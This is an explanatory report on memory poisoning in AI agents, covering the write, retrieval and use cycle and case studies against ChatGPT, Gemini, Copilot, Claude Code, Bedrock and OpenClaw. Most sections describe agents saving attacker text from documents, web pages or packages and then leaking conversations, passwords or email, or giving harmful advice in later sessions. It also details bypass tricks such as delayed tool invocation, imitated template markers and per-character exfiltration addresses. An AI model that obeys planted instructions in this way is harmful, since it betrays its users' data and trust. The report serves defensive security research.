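# How Long-Term Memory in AI Agents Turns One Exposure into a Lasting Change in Behavior

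## How an assistant's memory carries text from one session to the next

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini consist of a large language model, which generates text in response to the text it receives, and ordinary software around it. If that software also lets the model use tools, for instance to read email, browse the web or edit files, the whole system is usually called an agent. Many of these products now have long-term memory. They store notes about the user and the user's work, and give the model some of those notes when a new conversation begins. Memory poisoning is an attack on these notes. Someone places a false or hostile statement in a web page, document or email, and an agent reads it during an ordinary task and stores it. The stored version then influences later tasks that don't involve the original source.

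### Sessions and contexts

A session is one bounded conversation or task. Its context is all the text the model can work from during the session. According to developer documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the context includes the system prompt (standing instructions a developer puts before the conversation), every message, tool results, documents, and tool definitions. In some current models, the context can hold up to a million tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. Anthropic compares the context to working memory, as distinct from the text used to train the model.

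Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use does not change them. So when a new session begins with a fresh context, as Anthropic describes for its coding agent Claude Code, the model retains nothing from the previous session. A chat app may keep a transcript for the user, but the model can't read it unless the software puts it back into a context. Without that step, a hostile web page the model read on Monday is not available to it in Tuesday's session.

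That assumes Tuesday's chat is a new session, which it may not be. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, a manual page for the open-source agent Hermes, explains that a Telegram or Discord chat counts as one continuous session, which survives restarts and can run for weeks unless the user starts a new one. A hostile message early in such a chat could keep affecting the agent for weeks, even without long-term memory.

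### The invoice email

Memory poisoning builds on an older problem called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in outside content and the model follows them as if the user had given them. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) trace prompt injection to two limits of language models. A model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, with no structural boundary between instructions and data. It also cannot reliably tell which source a given sentence came from when the context contains text from several sources.

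*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, gives the example of an email falsely claiming that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address, which belongs to the attacker. An agent without memory that acts on this email may leak the one invoice it is handling. An agent with memory may store the claim as a user preference, and the leak can then recur with every later invoice, long after the email has dropped out of the context. Researchers have demonstrated similar attacks on commercial assistants since 2024.

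### The cycle, step by step

Yang and colleagues describe memory with two operations. Let M_t stand for everything in the store after session t, and x_t for the user's request in session t. Then:

M_t = U(M_(t-1), session t)

c_t = rho(M_(t-1), x_t)

The update U takes the old store and the record of the session just finished (the request, the agent's actions, what the tools returned, and the final answer) and produces the new store. The retrieval function rho takes the store as the previous session left it and the new request, and selects c_t, the text that the software places in the context next to that request. The store before the first session, M_0, is empty.

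Suppose that in session 1 the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. M_0 is empty, so c_1 is empty too. The agent opens the messages, one of which contains the false statement about invoices, and writes its summary. U then processes the session record, which includes the attacker's sentence, and produces M_1 with a planted entry, a note that the user wants invoices forwarded. Session 2 is about train tickets, and nothing harmful happens. In session 3 the user asks the agent to bill a client. Rho selects the note from M_2, c_3 carries it into the context, and the agent sends the invoice to the client and a copy to the outside address. A filter on the messages arriving in session 3 would find nothing hostile, because the attacker's email arrived in session 1.

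Since rho reads M_(t-1), a planted entry cannot act through memory in the session where the agent first reads the text. Any effect in session 1 is ordinary indirect prompt injection. Yang and colleagues found that agents stored the attacker's text much more often than they acted on it immediately. In their setup, the attacker places the hostile text in one tool result in one session and never touches the system prompt, the user's requests, the memory software or any later tool result.

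Yang and colleagues deliberately leave the form of U open, so it may stand for extracting facts, merging notes or linking them to one another. Products also don't always wait until the end of a session to write to memory. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the Claude apps save notes during the chat. Hermes also writes to disk immediately, but it loads its notes only at the start of a session, so a new note has no effect through that route until the next one. In systems such as Mem0, an open-source memory layer, a separate program processes the conversation on its own schedule. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden in Memory* that by the time that program runs, the system has already taken in any hostile text, so a defense can't intervene on the spot.

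### Write, retrieval and use

A planted entry changes later behavior only if the system writes it to memory, the software loads it into the context of a later session, and the model then acts on it, producing what the attacker wanted instead of what the user wanted. Pulipaka and colleagues call these three conditions injection, retrieval and adversarial usage. They define an attack's success as the product of three indicators, each equal to 1 if the step occurred and 0 if it did not, so the attack fails if any step fails. As a hypothetical example, if half of all exposures leave an entry behind, the software loads that entry in half of the later sessions, and the model acts on it in half of those, then the attacker gets the desired behavior in one out of eight later sessions.

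Each step can fail for ordinary reasons. The summary in session 1 may reduce the email to "a supplier wrote about billing". The user may never send another invoice. Even if the note reaches the context, the agent may check with the user before sending anything to a stranger. Loading a note does not force the model to follow it, even if the user wrote it. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the model treats memory files as context, and that anyone who wants to be certain an action is blocked should use a separate software control.

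Published figures for the three steps are not directly comparable, even when they share a name, because papers define the measures differently. Yang and colleagues count a write as successful even if only a fragment of the attacker's meaning survives in the store. Pulipaka and colleagues require the written memory to match the intended one in meaning, and Dash and colleagues require an entry that encodes the same directive for behavior. Two of the papers also use "retrieval success rate" for different things. Yang and colleagues mean the share of later sessions in which some of the planted content appears in the context. Dash and colleagues mean the share of successful writes after which the agent's response in a follow-up session reflects the planted directive, so their figure combines retrieval and use.

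The memory store is also a more reliable record of whether a write has happened than the conversation. Hermes saves a note only when the model calls the memory tool, and Nous Research warns that small models, roughly those under 30 billion parameters, often generate a message that something was saved without making the call. Hermes also runs a background review after a turn, which can save a note nobody asked for. By default, the user then gets a one-line notice that memory has changed, without the content.

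### How text gets into the store

Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels by which long-term memory gets written, according to what sets off the write and what determines the content.

The simplest way to get text into memory is an explicit instruction to remember it. A user tells the assistant to remember that she is a vegetarian, and the assistant stores this without judging whether it is worth storing. This method is vulnerable because an email can contain the same kind of instruction, which the user never typed. In the invoice case, the attacker would include a request to save the forwarding rule.

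A standing policy in the system prompt can lead a model to save information without any such request. Hermes saves user preferences, facts about the computer it runs on, corrections, project conventions and completed work. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation for its memory tool, the software automatically adds a passage to the system prompt telling the model to record its progress as it goes and to assume that its context might vanish at any moment. Under a policy like the one in Hermes, the invoice email doesn't need to contain a command. It can mention the forwarding arrangement as settled fact, and the model may judge that this is a preference it has been told to save.

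Compaction is the condensing of a long history into a summary when the context fills up. It need not involve long-term memory. The Claude apps, according to Anthropic, summarize earlier messages near the limit so that the same conversation can continue. Compaction becomes a memory write when the summary, or a set of notes taken just beforehand, goes into permanent storage. OpenClaw, another open-source agent, saves notes beforehand. Its *Memory overview* describes a turn before compaction, on by default and hidden from the user's conversation, that reminds the agent to save important context. Dash and colleagues see two weaknesses in this process. Compaction prompts typically do not ask the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources, and the model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so a claim about invoices that recurs across several documents is more likely to be kept.

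The remaining channel turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* presents this as a main attraction of the product. The agent saves procedures as "skills" and loads them in future sessions. A new kind of workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user, or plain success can trigger the save. If the agent forwarded an invoice once because of the email, the saved procedure may include the forwarding step as though it were a normal part of sending an invoice. Hermes also revises its skills as it uses them, and Dash and colleagues argue that every run without an error then counts as confirmation of the false step.

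Only the explicit instruction has to leave a recognizable command in the raw text. In the other channels, the model does some or all of the selecting, and the hostile text can look like any other information. This makes it much harder for a filter to catch hostile text by scanning incoming text for commands.

### Notes that always load and notes that load on request

The retrieval condition, rho, can be trivial to meet. Hermes keeps two small text files, one of up to 2,200 characters for the agent's notes and one of up to 1,375 characters for a profile of the user, and copies both into the system prompt at the start of every session, whatever the user has asked for. Claude Code also loads its automatic notes at the start of each conversation. A planted entry in such a file automatically meets the condition for as long as it stays there. The files' small size offers some protection, since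 Hermes has room for perhaps eight to fifteen agent notes and has to shorten or remove old ones to make space for more.

The alternative is to keep a large store and fetch the notes that resemble the request. A common method represents each note and each request as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the system loads the notes whose embeddings are closest to the request's. Other systems match keywords or follow links in a graph. Such a store can hold far more, and most of it stays out of any given context. Our planted entry would probably not be loaded when the user books a train.

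Selective retrieval gives the user only limited protection. An instruction about invoices does its harm when the user is dealing with invoices, and that is when a search by similarity will find it. An attacker can also make retrieval more likely. Pulipaka and colleagues showed how to reword an entry, without changing its meaning, so that it lies closer to a set of guessed future requests. The attacker needs no access to the store or to the later conversations. Selective retrieval does limit the damage when the attacker's aim isn't tied to a topic, such as changing how the agent treats every web page.

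In the versions that Dash and colleagues tested, Hermes always loaded its memory, while OpenClaw fetched memory only when the agent called a search tool. They attribute much of Hermes's greater vulnerability to that difference. According to its current documentation, OpenClaw no longer works that way. It loads a curated file of durable facts at the start of a session and searches its older daily notes on demand. It also now records where memories came from and does not automatically load files recorded as untrusted.

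### Facts, experiences and procedures

Long-term memory could store the invoice instruction as a fact, an experience, or a procedure. Factual memory consists of statements about the user or the world, such as "the user wants invoices forwarded." Experience memory records past actions and their results, for example that last month the agent billed a client, sent a copy to the outside address, and completed the task without trouble. Procedural memory contains steps to follow, such as drawing up the invoice, sending it to the client, and sending the copy. Dash and colleagues regard procedures as the most dangerous target because they directly govern what the agent does, whereas a fact or an experience only informs its reasoning.

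Procedures may also be harder to clean up. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) observes that a fact and a skill can both be stored as plain text, but the skill may be compiled from several past tasks. Someone who finds a suspicious step in it then has to work out which of those tasks it came from.

### How memory poisoning differs from its neighbors

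In single-session injection, the hostile text must be in the context each time it has an effect. Memory poisoning needs only one successful write, so some people compare it to stored cross-site scripting, an old type of attack on websites. Dash and colleagues go further and call memory poisoning fundamentally different from single-session injection. That seems right for a plausible false fact, which contains no instruction, but too strong for an explicit command to remember, which is an indirect prompt injection whose target action is a memory write.

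Poisoning a fixed document collection is similar to poisoning an agent's memory. Many assistants answer questions by searching a body of documents, such as a company's manuals, and an attacker who gets a false document into that collection also causes an effect that outlasts one session. The retrieval and use conditions still apply, but the write condition does not, because the agent does not write the collection. The false document stays in the attacker's own words until a person removes it. In contrast, an agent adds text to its memory during its ordinary work, usually rewording it, and later sessions may copy a planted entry, merge it with others or displace it.

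Corrupt training data changes a model's weights, so it affects everyone who uses the model, and nobody can open the weights and delete a sentence. A planted memory entry affects only those who share the store, often a single user, and in most products it is text that a person can read and remove. One exception is MemT-1.0, a system cited in a survey by Lin and colleagues. Its memory is a matrix of numbers that changes with use while the learned parameters stay fixed, and correcting one fact means finding out which updates carried it. Lin and colleagues also explain that a larger context window improves recall within a session, but nothing in it passes to the next session unless some other mechanism carries it there.

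### Which products have memory, and how to inspect it

All of the large consumer assistants have some form of memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on plan and region. Users can correct or delete items under Settings > Personalization > Memory. OpenAI cautions that the memory summary there may omit details, and that the list of sources under a response may not show everything that shaped it.

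Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans and off by default for team and enterprise plans. Users can read, edit and delete each topic under Settings > Memory, or reset the whole memory. Gemini keeps what users have asked it to save under "Personal context" in its settings, where they can edit or delete each item, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Microsoft says users of the consumer version of Copilot can delete single memories or all of them. The Microsoft 365 version shows a "Memory updated" notice when it saves something and lists saved memories under Microsoft's Personalization settings. Hermes and OpenClaw users can open the memory files in a text editor. Hermes also has a setting, off by default, that holds every write until the user approves it.

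OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all say that a saved memory can survive the deletion of the chat it came from, so a user who notices a suspicious email and deletes the chat about it may leave the planted entry in memory. Company administrators have limited means of catching such entries. Microsoft says in its documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot that administrators can search and delete users' memories but cannot restrict what kind of information is saved, and that the audit log does not record memory actions.

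## Demonstrations on commercial assistants since 2024

Since May 2024, security researchers have planted entries in the memories of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and several agents, and have shown that these entries can change later conversations. Nearly all of this evidence comes from case reports, in which a researcher builds an attack, refines it until it works, informs the vendor and publishes a description, often with a video. A case report shows that a planted entry can be written, retrieved and used in a shipped product under the stated conditions. It gives no success rate, because researchers rarely count the failures. It also can't show how often real attackers do the same thing, or how long a planted entry usually lasts. Many of the researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks.

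### False memories in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to free, Plus, Team and Enterprise accounts that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The feature was on by default. The model had a tool for saving memories, and the software put the saved entries into the system prompt of every new chat. In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested whether outside text could cause the model to save a memory.

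*ChatGPT*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes three ways he tried to plant false memories in the assistant. The easiest was a Google Doc. ChatGPT had just become able to open files from Google Drive and OneDrive, and when Rehberger referred to a prepared document in a chat, ChatGPT saved every bullet point in it as a memory. It then recalled and used these memories in a new chat. Uploading an image that contained instructions also worked. Rehberger could create dozens of false memories at once, and he could delete all the real ones with a simple injected instruction.

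Browsing was harder to exploit, because ChatGPT fetched Rehberger's web page but didn't call the memory tool. He first suspected a fixed rule in the software, such as one that disables tools once outside text enters the chat. He then found that a page that also asked for an image could get both the image and the memory, so no such rule existed. That trick worked "at least 2-3 times". Another, which delayed the write to a later turn, worked a few times but was "flaky". He doesn't say how many attempts failed.

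When the attack wrote to memory, ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" notice, and clicking it opened the new entry. A user who knew what the notice meant could have caught the write as it happened.

### The "model safety issue"

OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. A model safety issue is, roughly, undesirable output, which developers try to reduce through training and filtering. A security vulnerability lets an outsider do something the software should prevent, and it usually leads to a dated fix. Rehberger objected that an outsider who can add and delete entries in someone's profile has damaged the integrity of stored data, which is a security problem by any ordinary standard. He asked for the reason for the decision and couldn't explain why browsing had some protection while documents and images had none.

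He then looked for harms that would be harder to dismiss. In *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a web page or document got ChatGPT to save a false memory that the user preferred to be told the service was down for maintenance. ChatGPT then gave that answer to everything, in every new chat, until the user found and deleted the entry. The attacker gained nothing except disruption, but because ChatGPT loaded every entry into every chat, one sentence was enough to disable the whole product for that user. A user who knew that the memory list existed could fix the problem in a minute.

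### SpAIware

The demonstration that got a fix combined memory with an older method of extracting data. If an answer contains an image stored on an outside server, the user's app requests the image from that server, and the address of the request can carry text. An injected instruction can make the model put the user's words into the address, where the server's owner can read them. Rehberger had reported this method to OpenAI in April 2023. That December, OpenAI added a check on whether an address was safe to display, but only in the web version. The check ran in the user's app, so each app needed it separately. The iOS app didn't have it, nor did the macOS and Android apps released in 2024.

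Before assistants had long-term memory, such a leak ended with the chat. In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a working demonstration of an attack he later published as *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The user asks ChatGPT to open a web page in the macOS app, and text on the page gets the model to save an instruction in its memory. Following that instruction, ChatGPT adds an image from the attacker's server to its answers, with the conversation in the image's address. The image can be invisible, and every new chat sends the attacker what the user types and what ChatGPT replies. Sometime in July the injected text stopped working and Rehberger had to find a new version, so the exact text of an attack can soon stop working even when the weakness behind it remains.

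OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024, in version 1.2024.247, and Rehberger presented the attack at a conference on September 20. The fix blocked the route the attack used to send data out, but, as Rehberger stressed, websites and documents could still save arbitrary content to memory.

After a fix of this kind, a planted SpAIware entry still loads into each chat, and the model may still try to display the image, but the app no longer fetches it. A planted false fact or standing refusal works as before, because neither depends on sending data out. The protection against theft lasts only until someone finds another way to extract data. Rehberger noted at the time that the address check still let small amounts of information through.

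A vendor has a practical reason to restrict outgoing data first. A check on outgoing addresses is ordinary software that can apply the same rule every time, whereas blocking a write to memory requires working out whether the user really wanted something saved. Rehberger argued in a later talk that outside communication is the only part of such a system on which a vendor can realistically enforce a rule. Still, it is odd that the vendor called the memory write a matter of model safety in May, then in September fixed a theft that depended on it.

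### Gemini and the user's "yes"

Google's Gemini had a better defense against memory writes than ChatGPT had in 2024. It generally did not call sensitive tools, apparently including the one for saving memories, while processing untrusted text. Rehberger got around this defense in Gemini Advanced, the only version with memory at the time, by having it read the untrusted text first and save the memory later. He describes the method in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

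The user uploads a document containing hidden text and asks Gemini for a summary. The hidden text makes Gemini end the summary with an instruction to save certain facts about the user if the user's next message contains a certain common word, followed by a friendly question that invites a reply. When the user answers "yes", Gemini is no longer processing the document and the latest message comes from the user, so the system treats the memory write as the user's request. In the demonstration, "no" worked just as well. Gemini saved several false personal details and repeated one of them, a wrong age, when Rehberger asked.

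The attack works only if the user uploads the document, keeps chatting and overlooks an odd sentence in the summary. Gemini also displayed a notice that it had saved information, with a link to what it saved. These conditions are plausible, since people often skim summaries and answer friendly questions, but each one makes the attack less likely to succeed, and nobody has measured by how much.

Rehberger reported the attack to Google in December 2024. He published it on February 10, 2025, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*. Google assessed it as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact, and let the product team decide whether to fix it. Rehberger answered that even a rare attack can do significant harm to the person it hits. Google had known about the delaying technique for more than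 a year. According to Techzine, the company had blocked the known method of extracting data with an earlier version of the attack, but then did nothing further about the underlying problem. OpenAI made the same choice with SpAIware. Whether the two companies' ratings were right depends on how persistence should count in such an assessment, which is discussed later in this report.

### ChatGPT's separate browsing model

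By late 2024, OpenAI had partly separated ChatGPT's web browsing from its memory. ChatGPT opened web pages through a second model, which the security company Tenable calls SearchGPT. This model had no access to the user's memories or the rest of the conversation, so an instruction on a page could take over the model without exposing either.

Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) showed that an attack could pass from the browsing model to ChatGPT through the browsing model's answer. The attacker leaves a comment under a blog post, and the user asks ChatGPT for a summary. The browsing model follows the comment and includes new instructions in its output. ChatGPT then receives those instructions in its own side of the conversation and can act on them, including by saving a memory. In Tenable's demonstration, the saved memory told ChatGPT to leak private information in every later response. To get the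 data past OpenAI's address check, the researchers used tracking links on Microsoft's search site Bing, which the check always accepted, and leaked the information one letter at a time. HackedGPT thus revealed another way to extract data fourteen months after the SpAIware fix.

The isolation failed because the two models still exchanged text. Such isolation protects memory only if the main model treats everything the browsing model returns as untrusted, and ChatGPT's main model did not.

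According to Tenable's advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, OpenAI repeatedly referred the researchers to a bug-reporting platform they couldn't use. The researchers sent their full report on December 30, 2024, and asked for a status update six times between January and mid-March 2025. The advisory records no answer and lists the memory flaw as unpatched. When Tenable published the larger study in November 2025, it said that OpenAI had fixed some of the issues but that several others still worked on GPT-5, then the newest model. Tenable shows the memory demonstration only for the older GPT-4o.

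Other researchers found ways to write to ChatGPT's memory without giving the model a page or document to read. In April 2025, Tenable reported that a link to ChatGPT could contain a request that the site submitted automatically when the user clicked, so a link could ask for a memory write in the user's name. According to *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, OpenAI responded by restricting automatic submission and improving its address check. In October 2025, the browser-security company LayerX described a forged web request that used the victim's existing login to put malicious instructions into memory, but it withheld the technical details. Filtering what the model reads would not stop this kind of forged request, because the text enters memory before any model sees it.

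### A test agent on Amazon Bedrock

When ChatGPT or Gemini saved a memory because of text it had read, it did so during the conversation and usually notified the user. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked the step that runs after the conversation in its report *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 9, 2025).

Amazon Bedrock Agents is a service companies use to build agents. When memory is on, a language model summarizes each session after it ends. This summarizer is the update U in the earlier notation. The service stores the summary and adds it to the system instructions of the same user's later sessions. Developers can keep summaries for up to 365 days.

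Unit 42 built a travel assistant that could book trips and read websites, using Amazon's default prompts and Nova Premier model. The user asks the assistant to read a page about national parks that contains invisible text. This text is aimed at the summarizer that runs at the end of the session, so the assistant answers the user normally. The summarizer then receives a transcript that includes the whole page. The hidden text imitates the markers that Amazon's template uses to separate the conversation from the instructions, so the summarizer treats part of the page as instructions. The resulting summary correctly lists the user's goals and the assistant's actions, but it also includes an invented topic containing the attacker's instructions.

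Several days later, the user returns to book a flight. The assistant books it and sends a confirmation. It also adds the booking details to a web address on the attacker's server and opens that address with its usual tool for reading websites. The user sees nothing unusual in either session.

The case shows that an agent can save a corrupted memory even when the conversation shows no sign of an attack. But Unit 42 attacked an agent it had built itself on Amazon's commercial Bedrock platform, with the Guardrails filter off. Amazon welcomed the research and replied that customers can easily prevent the problem by turning on Guardrails with its policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 agrees that Guardrails and Amazon's optional input screening can mitigate this particular attack, and says that the flaw is not in Bedrock itself. It published no test with these protections on, and Amazon issued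 no patch because neither side thought the platform needed one. The demonstration's practical importance therefore depends on how many developers keep the default settings, and Unit 42 has no figures on that.

### ZombieAgent

In September 2025 Zvika Babo of the security company Radware told OpenAI about a set of attacks on ChatGPT. The attacks were made public on January 8, 2026, according to the OECD incident monitor's entry *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026). By then OpenAI had added two rules to stop this sort of attack. A chat that used connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, could not use memory, and ChatGPT could not open an attacker's web address that came from memory.

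Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a gap in the first rule. A chat that had used a connector could not then use memory, but a chat could read memory first and then use a connector. The attack wrote to memory without a connector, through a file that the user shared directly with ChatGPT. The file added two standing instructions to memory. Whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT was to find an email from the attacker by its subject line and carry out the instructions in it. ChatGPT was also to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

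This design also avoids the second rule, because the planted entry contains only a reason to open an email, and the web addresses are in that email. Keeping the harmful instructions in the inbox instead of the memory store also gives the attacker some flexibility. A user who inspected the memory list would find an odd habit of checking a certain email, but nothing about theft.

OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from adding text to web addresses, which blocked the method behind SpAIware. Radware got around this by supplying a complete address for each character, so that ChatGPT could spell out the data by opening the addresses in order. In another test, which did not require extracting any data, the researchers altered a medical history stored in memory, and ChatGPT then gave harmful advice based on it. Radware also describes the attack spreading from one person's inbox to the next, but through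 email rather than memory.

Radware's timeline lists a "100% success rate" for an improved version submitted on September 29. It doesn't give the number of trials or say which attack the figure refers to, so the figure can't be treated as a measured rate. The next day, BugCrowd, the platform through which OpenAI receives such reports, confirmed that it had reproduced the attack, so at least one party outside Radware got it to work. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on December 16, 2025. Radware does not say whether the fix blocks the memory write, the later use of the connector or the exfiltration of data.

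### Coding agents

A coding agent reads source files written by strangers and often has permission to run commands, so a planted entry can do more there than in a chat app. In 2025 Rehberger repeated the SpAIware attack on Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. *Windsurf*, another post on Embrace The Red, reports that the attack needed only a comment in a source file. When the developer asked the agent to analyze the file, it saved the attacker's instruction to memory without asking for approval, and a tiny transparent image then leaked details of the conversation. The only sign was a small message in the interface, and the stored entry was several clicks away in the settings. Rehberger mentions that he had missed the agent adding a few memories during normal use.

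He reported the flaw on May 30, 2025. Windsurf acknowledged it within days and then stopped answering, so he published after three months with the details removed. The company then promised fixes but gave no date. Two competing agents, Devin and Manus, already had a simpler protection, which was to suggest a memory to the user instead of saving it automatically.

In the best-known case on Claude Code, Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco used a package, a bundle of code that other programs build on. Node.js packages can run a script as they install. When the user asks Claude Code to set up a project, the agent offers to install what the project needs. If the user agrees, the script overwrites the memory files of every project on the machine. It also changes a setting that adds text to each of the user's prompts, and turns automatic memory back on if the user has disabled it.

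The researchers first stored a harmless instruction to start every answer with a fixed phrase, and Claude Code followed it on every prompt. They then stored bad security advice written as project requirements. When they asked where to keep a secret access key, the agent recommended writing it into the shared source code, argued against the safer alternatives and offered to set up the files.

A program wrote to the memory files here, and the model was not tricked into saving anything. The case is therefore good evidence about retrieval and use, but no evidence about whether an agent will save hostile text that it reads. Anthropic responded by changing how the user's memories are used. Starting with version 2.1.50, Claude Code no longer puts them into the system prompt, which gives them less authority over the model. Any script that runs with the user's permissions can still change the files.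 Anthropic told Cisco that this is intentional, and that users are responsible for checking the code they install. That seems fair for the script itself, which could have done plenty of damage without touching memory. But a user who deletes the malicious package may not think to check the agent's memory.

The attack was publicly known as MemoryTrap by mid-April 2026, when Habler discussed it in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026). The interview presents it as showing how one poisoned entry can spread across sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts). Cisco's write-up demonstrates an effect only across projects and sessions on one machine, and raises spread to teammates as a possibility.

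### OpenClaw

Personal agents such as OpenClaw have the weaknesses of both chat assistants and coding agents, because they read their owner's email and documents and can run commands on the owner's computer. Two teams attacked OpenClaw in February 2026. According to MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page that imitated OpenClaw's internal control markers. The model then ran a script without telling the user, and the script placed lasting instructions in the system prompts of future sessions.

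Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes how the security company Zenity attacked OpenClaw in two steps. In the scenario, an employee has connected the agent to their employer's Slack and Google accounts. The agent processes a document that looks like ordinary business text but contains hidden instructions further down. These lead it to add a new Telegram chat channel that belongs to the attacker, who can then write to the agent as though they were its owner.

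The attacker used this channel to change SOUL.md, a file describing the agent's character and limits that OpenClaw loads in every interaction. The attacker also had the agent create a scheduled task on the computer that rewrote the file every two minutes with instructions to fetch further orders from an outside server. Deleting the Telegram channel would not end the attack, and the task would overwrite a cleaned file within two minutes.

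The document changed a setting, and the attacker then edited the memory by hand, so the agent did not absorb a false note during ordinary work. Still, reading one document once led to a lasting change in behavior, and the scheduled task shows that an attacker can leave behind more than altered memory. Zenity says the attack needs no software bug because every step uses a function OpenClaw is supposed to have. Zenity reports no response from the project. OpenClaw's more recent practice of recording where memories came from might not have helped, since the edit came through a channel the agent had been told to trust.

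### Microsoft Copilot

Among the vendors in these reports, only Microsoft treated memory writes as a separate problem to fix. Rehberger reported several flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot and the consumer version in the autumn of 2025, and presented them the following year in *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. A document could add or delete memories in the business version. One planted preference made Copilot answer English questions in Mandarin.

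The full attack reused the delaying technique from Gemini. The user uploads a biography of Albert Einstein, asks for a summary and answers a closing question with "yes" or "no". Copilot then saves an instruction about passwords and codes and shows a "Memory updated" message in small print. Whenever the user later pastes a password or code into a chat, Copilot displays a small web page that loads a font from the attacker's server, and the font request includes the secret. Microsoft had blocked outside images in this feature but overlooked fonts.

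Microsoft reported the memory writes fixed in December 2025 and fixed the font route on March 5, 2026. Rehberger suspects that the first fix is more model training and filtering of incoming text, which would make a write less likely but still possible. On the consumer version, an uploaded file could write memories, and a separate attack through the Edge browser could send the stored memories out. Rehberger isn't sure that both flaws ever existed at the same time, so he doesn't claim that they allowed a lasting leak.

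In December 2025, the month in which Microsoft reported fixing Rehberger's uploaded-file attack, the security company Varonis told Microsoft that a web page could also plant a memory in the consumer version of Copilot. In Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the user asks Copilot to summarize a page with hidden text, and Copilot gives a normal summary but also saves a new memory. In one test, the stored entry made Copilot describe a known security flaw as harmless. Varonis combined this attack with two other weaknesses: a link that ran a prompt as soon as it opened and a way to send out data from connected accounts. Microsoft released patches on August 18, 2026.

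According to the United Nations University, CoSnitch has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. OpenAI had not counted a memory write as a vulnerability in 2024, Google had rated one low in likelihood and impact, and Tenable rated its own ChatGPT finding as medium. These ratings don't measure the same thing, because the CoSnitch score applies to a chain that can steal email with one click, and the memory write is only one part of that chain.

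Varonis says a planted instruction stays in Copilot's memory until the user deletes it, because the memory does not expire and changing a password does not clear it. Varonis inferred this from how the product works. Nobody left a planted entry in a real account for months to check whether it remained and still had an effect. Varonis also says it has seen no evidence of anyone using the attack outside its own tests.

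## What has been observed outside the laboratory

People have tried to plant entries in the memory that AI assistants keep for their users. The best-documented attempts come from ordinary businesses that want assistants to recommend them. It is mostly unclear whether these attempts worked. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which a planted entry in a real user's assistant memory led to identifiable harm.

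### "Summarize with AI" buttons

In *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, Microsoft (2026) described a marketing practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Some websites have a button that offers to summarize the page with an AI assistant. The button links to the assistant's site, and the link's address contains a prompt, so a click opens the assistant with the prompt already filled in. Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok all accept such links. In the cases Microsoft collected, the prompt combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company, often as a trusted source on its subject.

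This is an explicit instruction to remember, as in the invoice email, but it arrives as the user's own message instead of as outside content. Microsoft says Copilot distinguishes the user's instructions from external content, but that seems to help little here because the hostile text is in the user's message. The user could notice the text by hovering over the button, which shows the full address, or by reading the prompt if the assistant fills it in without sending it. Microsoft describes the prompts as running automatically on a click, but that may not be true of every assistant, since OpenAI restricted automatic submission in ChatGPT after Tenable's 2025 report.

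Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind ("over 50" in the report's summary). They came from 31 real companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the companies sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were designed to store whole passages of marketing copy in memory.

Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including website plugins and CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding these buttons to a site. Their promoters present them as a way to "build presence in AI memory", much as promoters of earlier tools promised a better position in search results. Some of the companies may not have thought of the practice as an attack.

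### Fifty prompts and no write rate

Microsoft doesn't report how many of the prompts produced a stored memory. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behavior people had reported earlier. The report shows a stored entry that names a website as a trusted source, but the website is fictional.

The harms in the report are also hypothetical. It opens with a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because of a memory planted weeks earlier. Microsoft then says "this isn't a thought experiment", which is true of the attempts to plant memories, but it observed no such contract, and the provider's name is made up. The business that fails after bad investment advice and the parent who gets a misleading answer about an online game are hypothetical too.

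The number 50 counts different prompts. It doesn't measure how many emails carried them or how many people clicked. Microsoft found the prompts in email, although the trend it describes is mainly about buttons on websites, so the count leaves out any button that never appeared in an email. The search method may also have shaped the results. Microsoft says every prompt contained a phrase meant to make the effect last, such as a request to remember, and the searches it published for its customers look for exactly those words. If its researchers searched in a similar way, they would have missed a link that simply stated a false preference.

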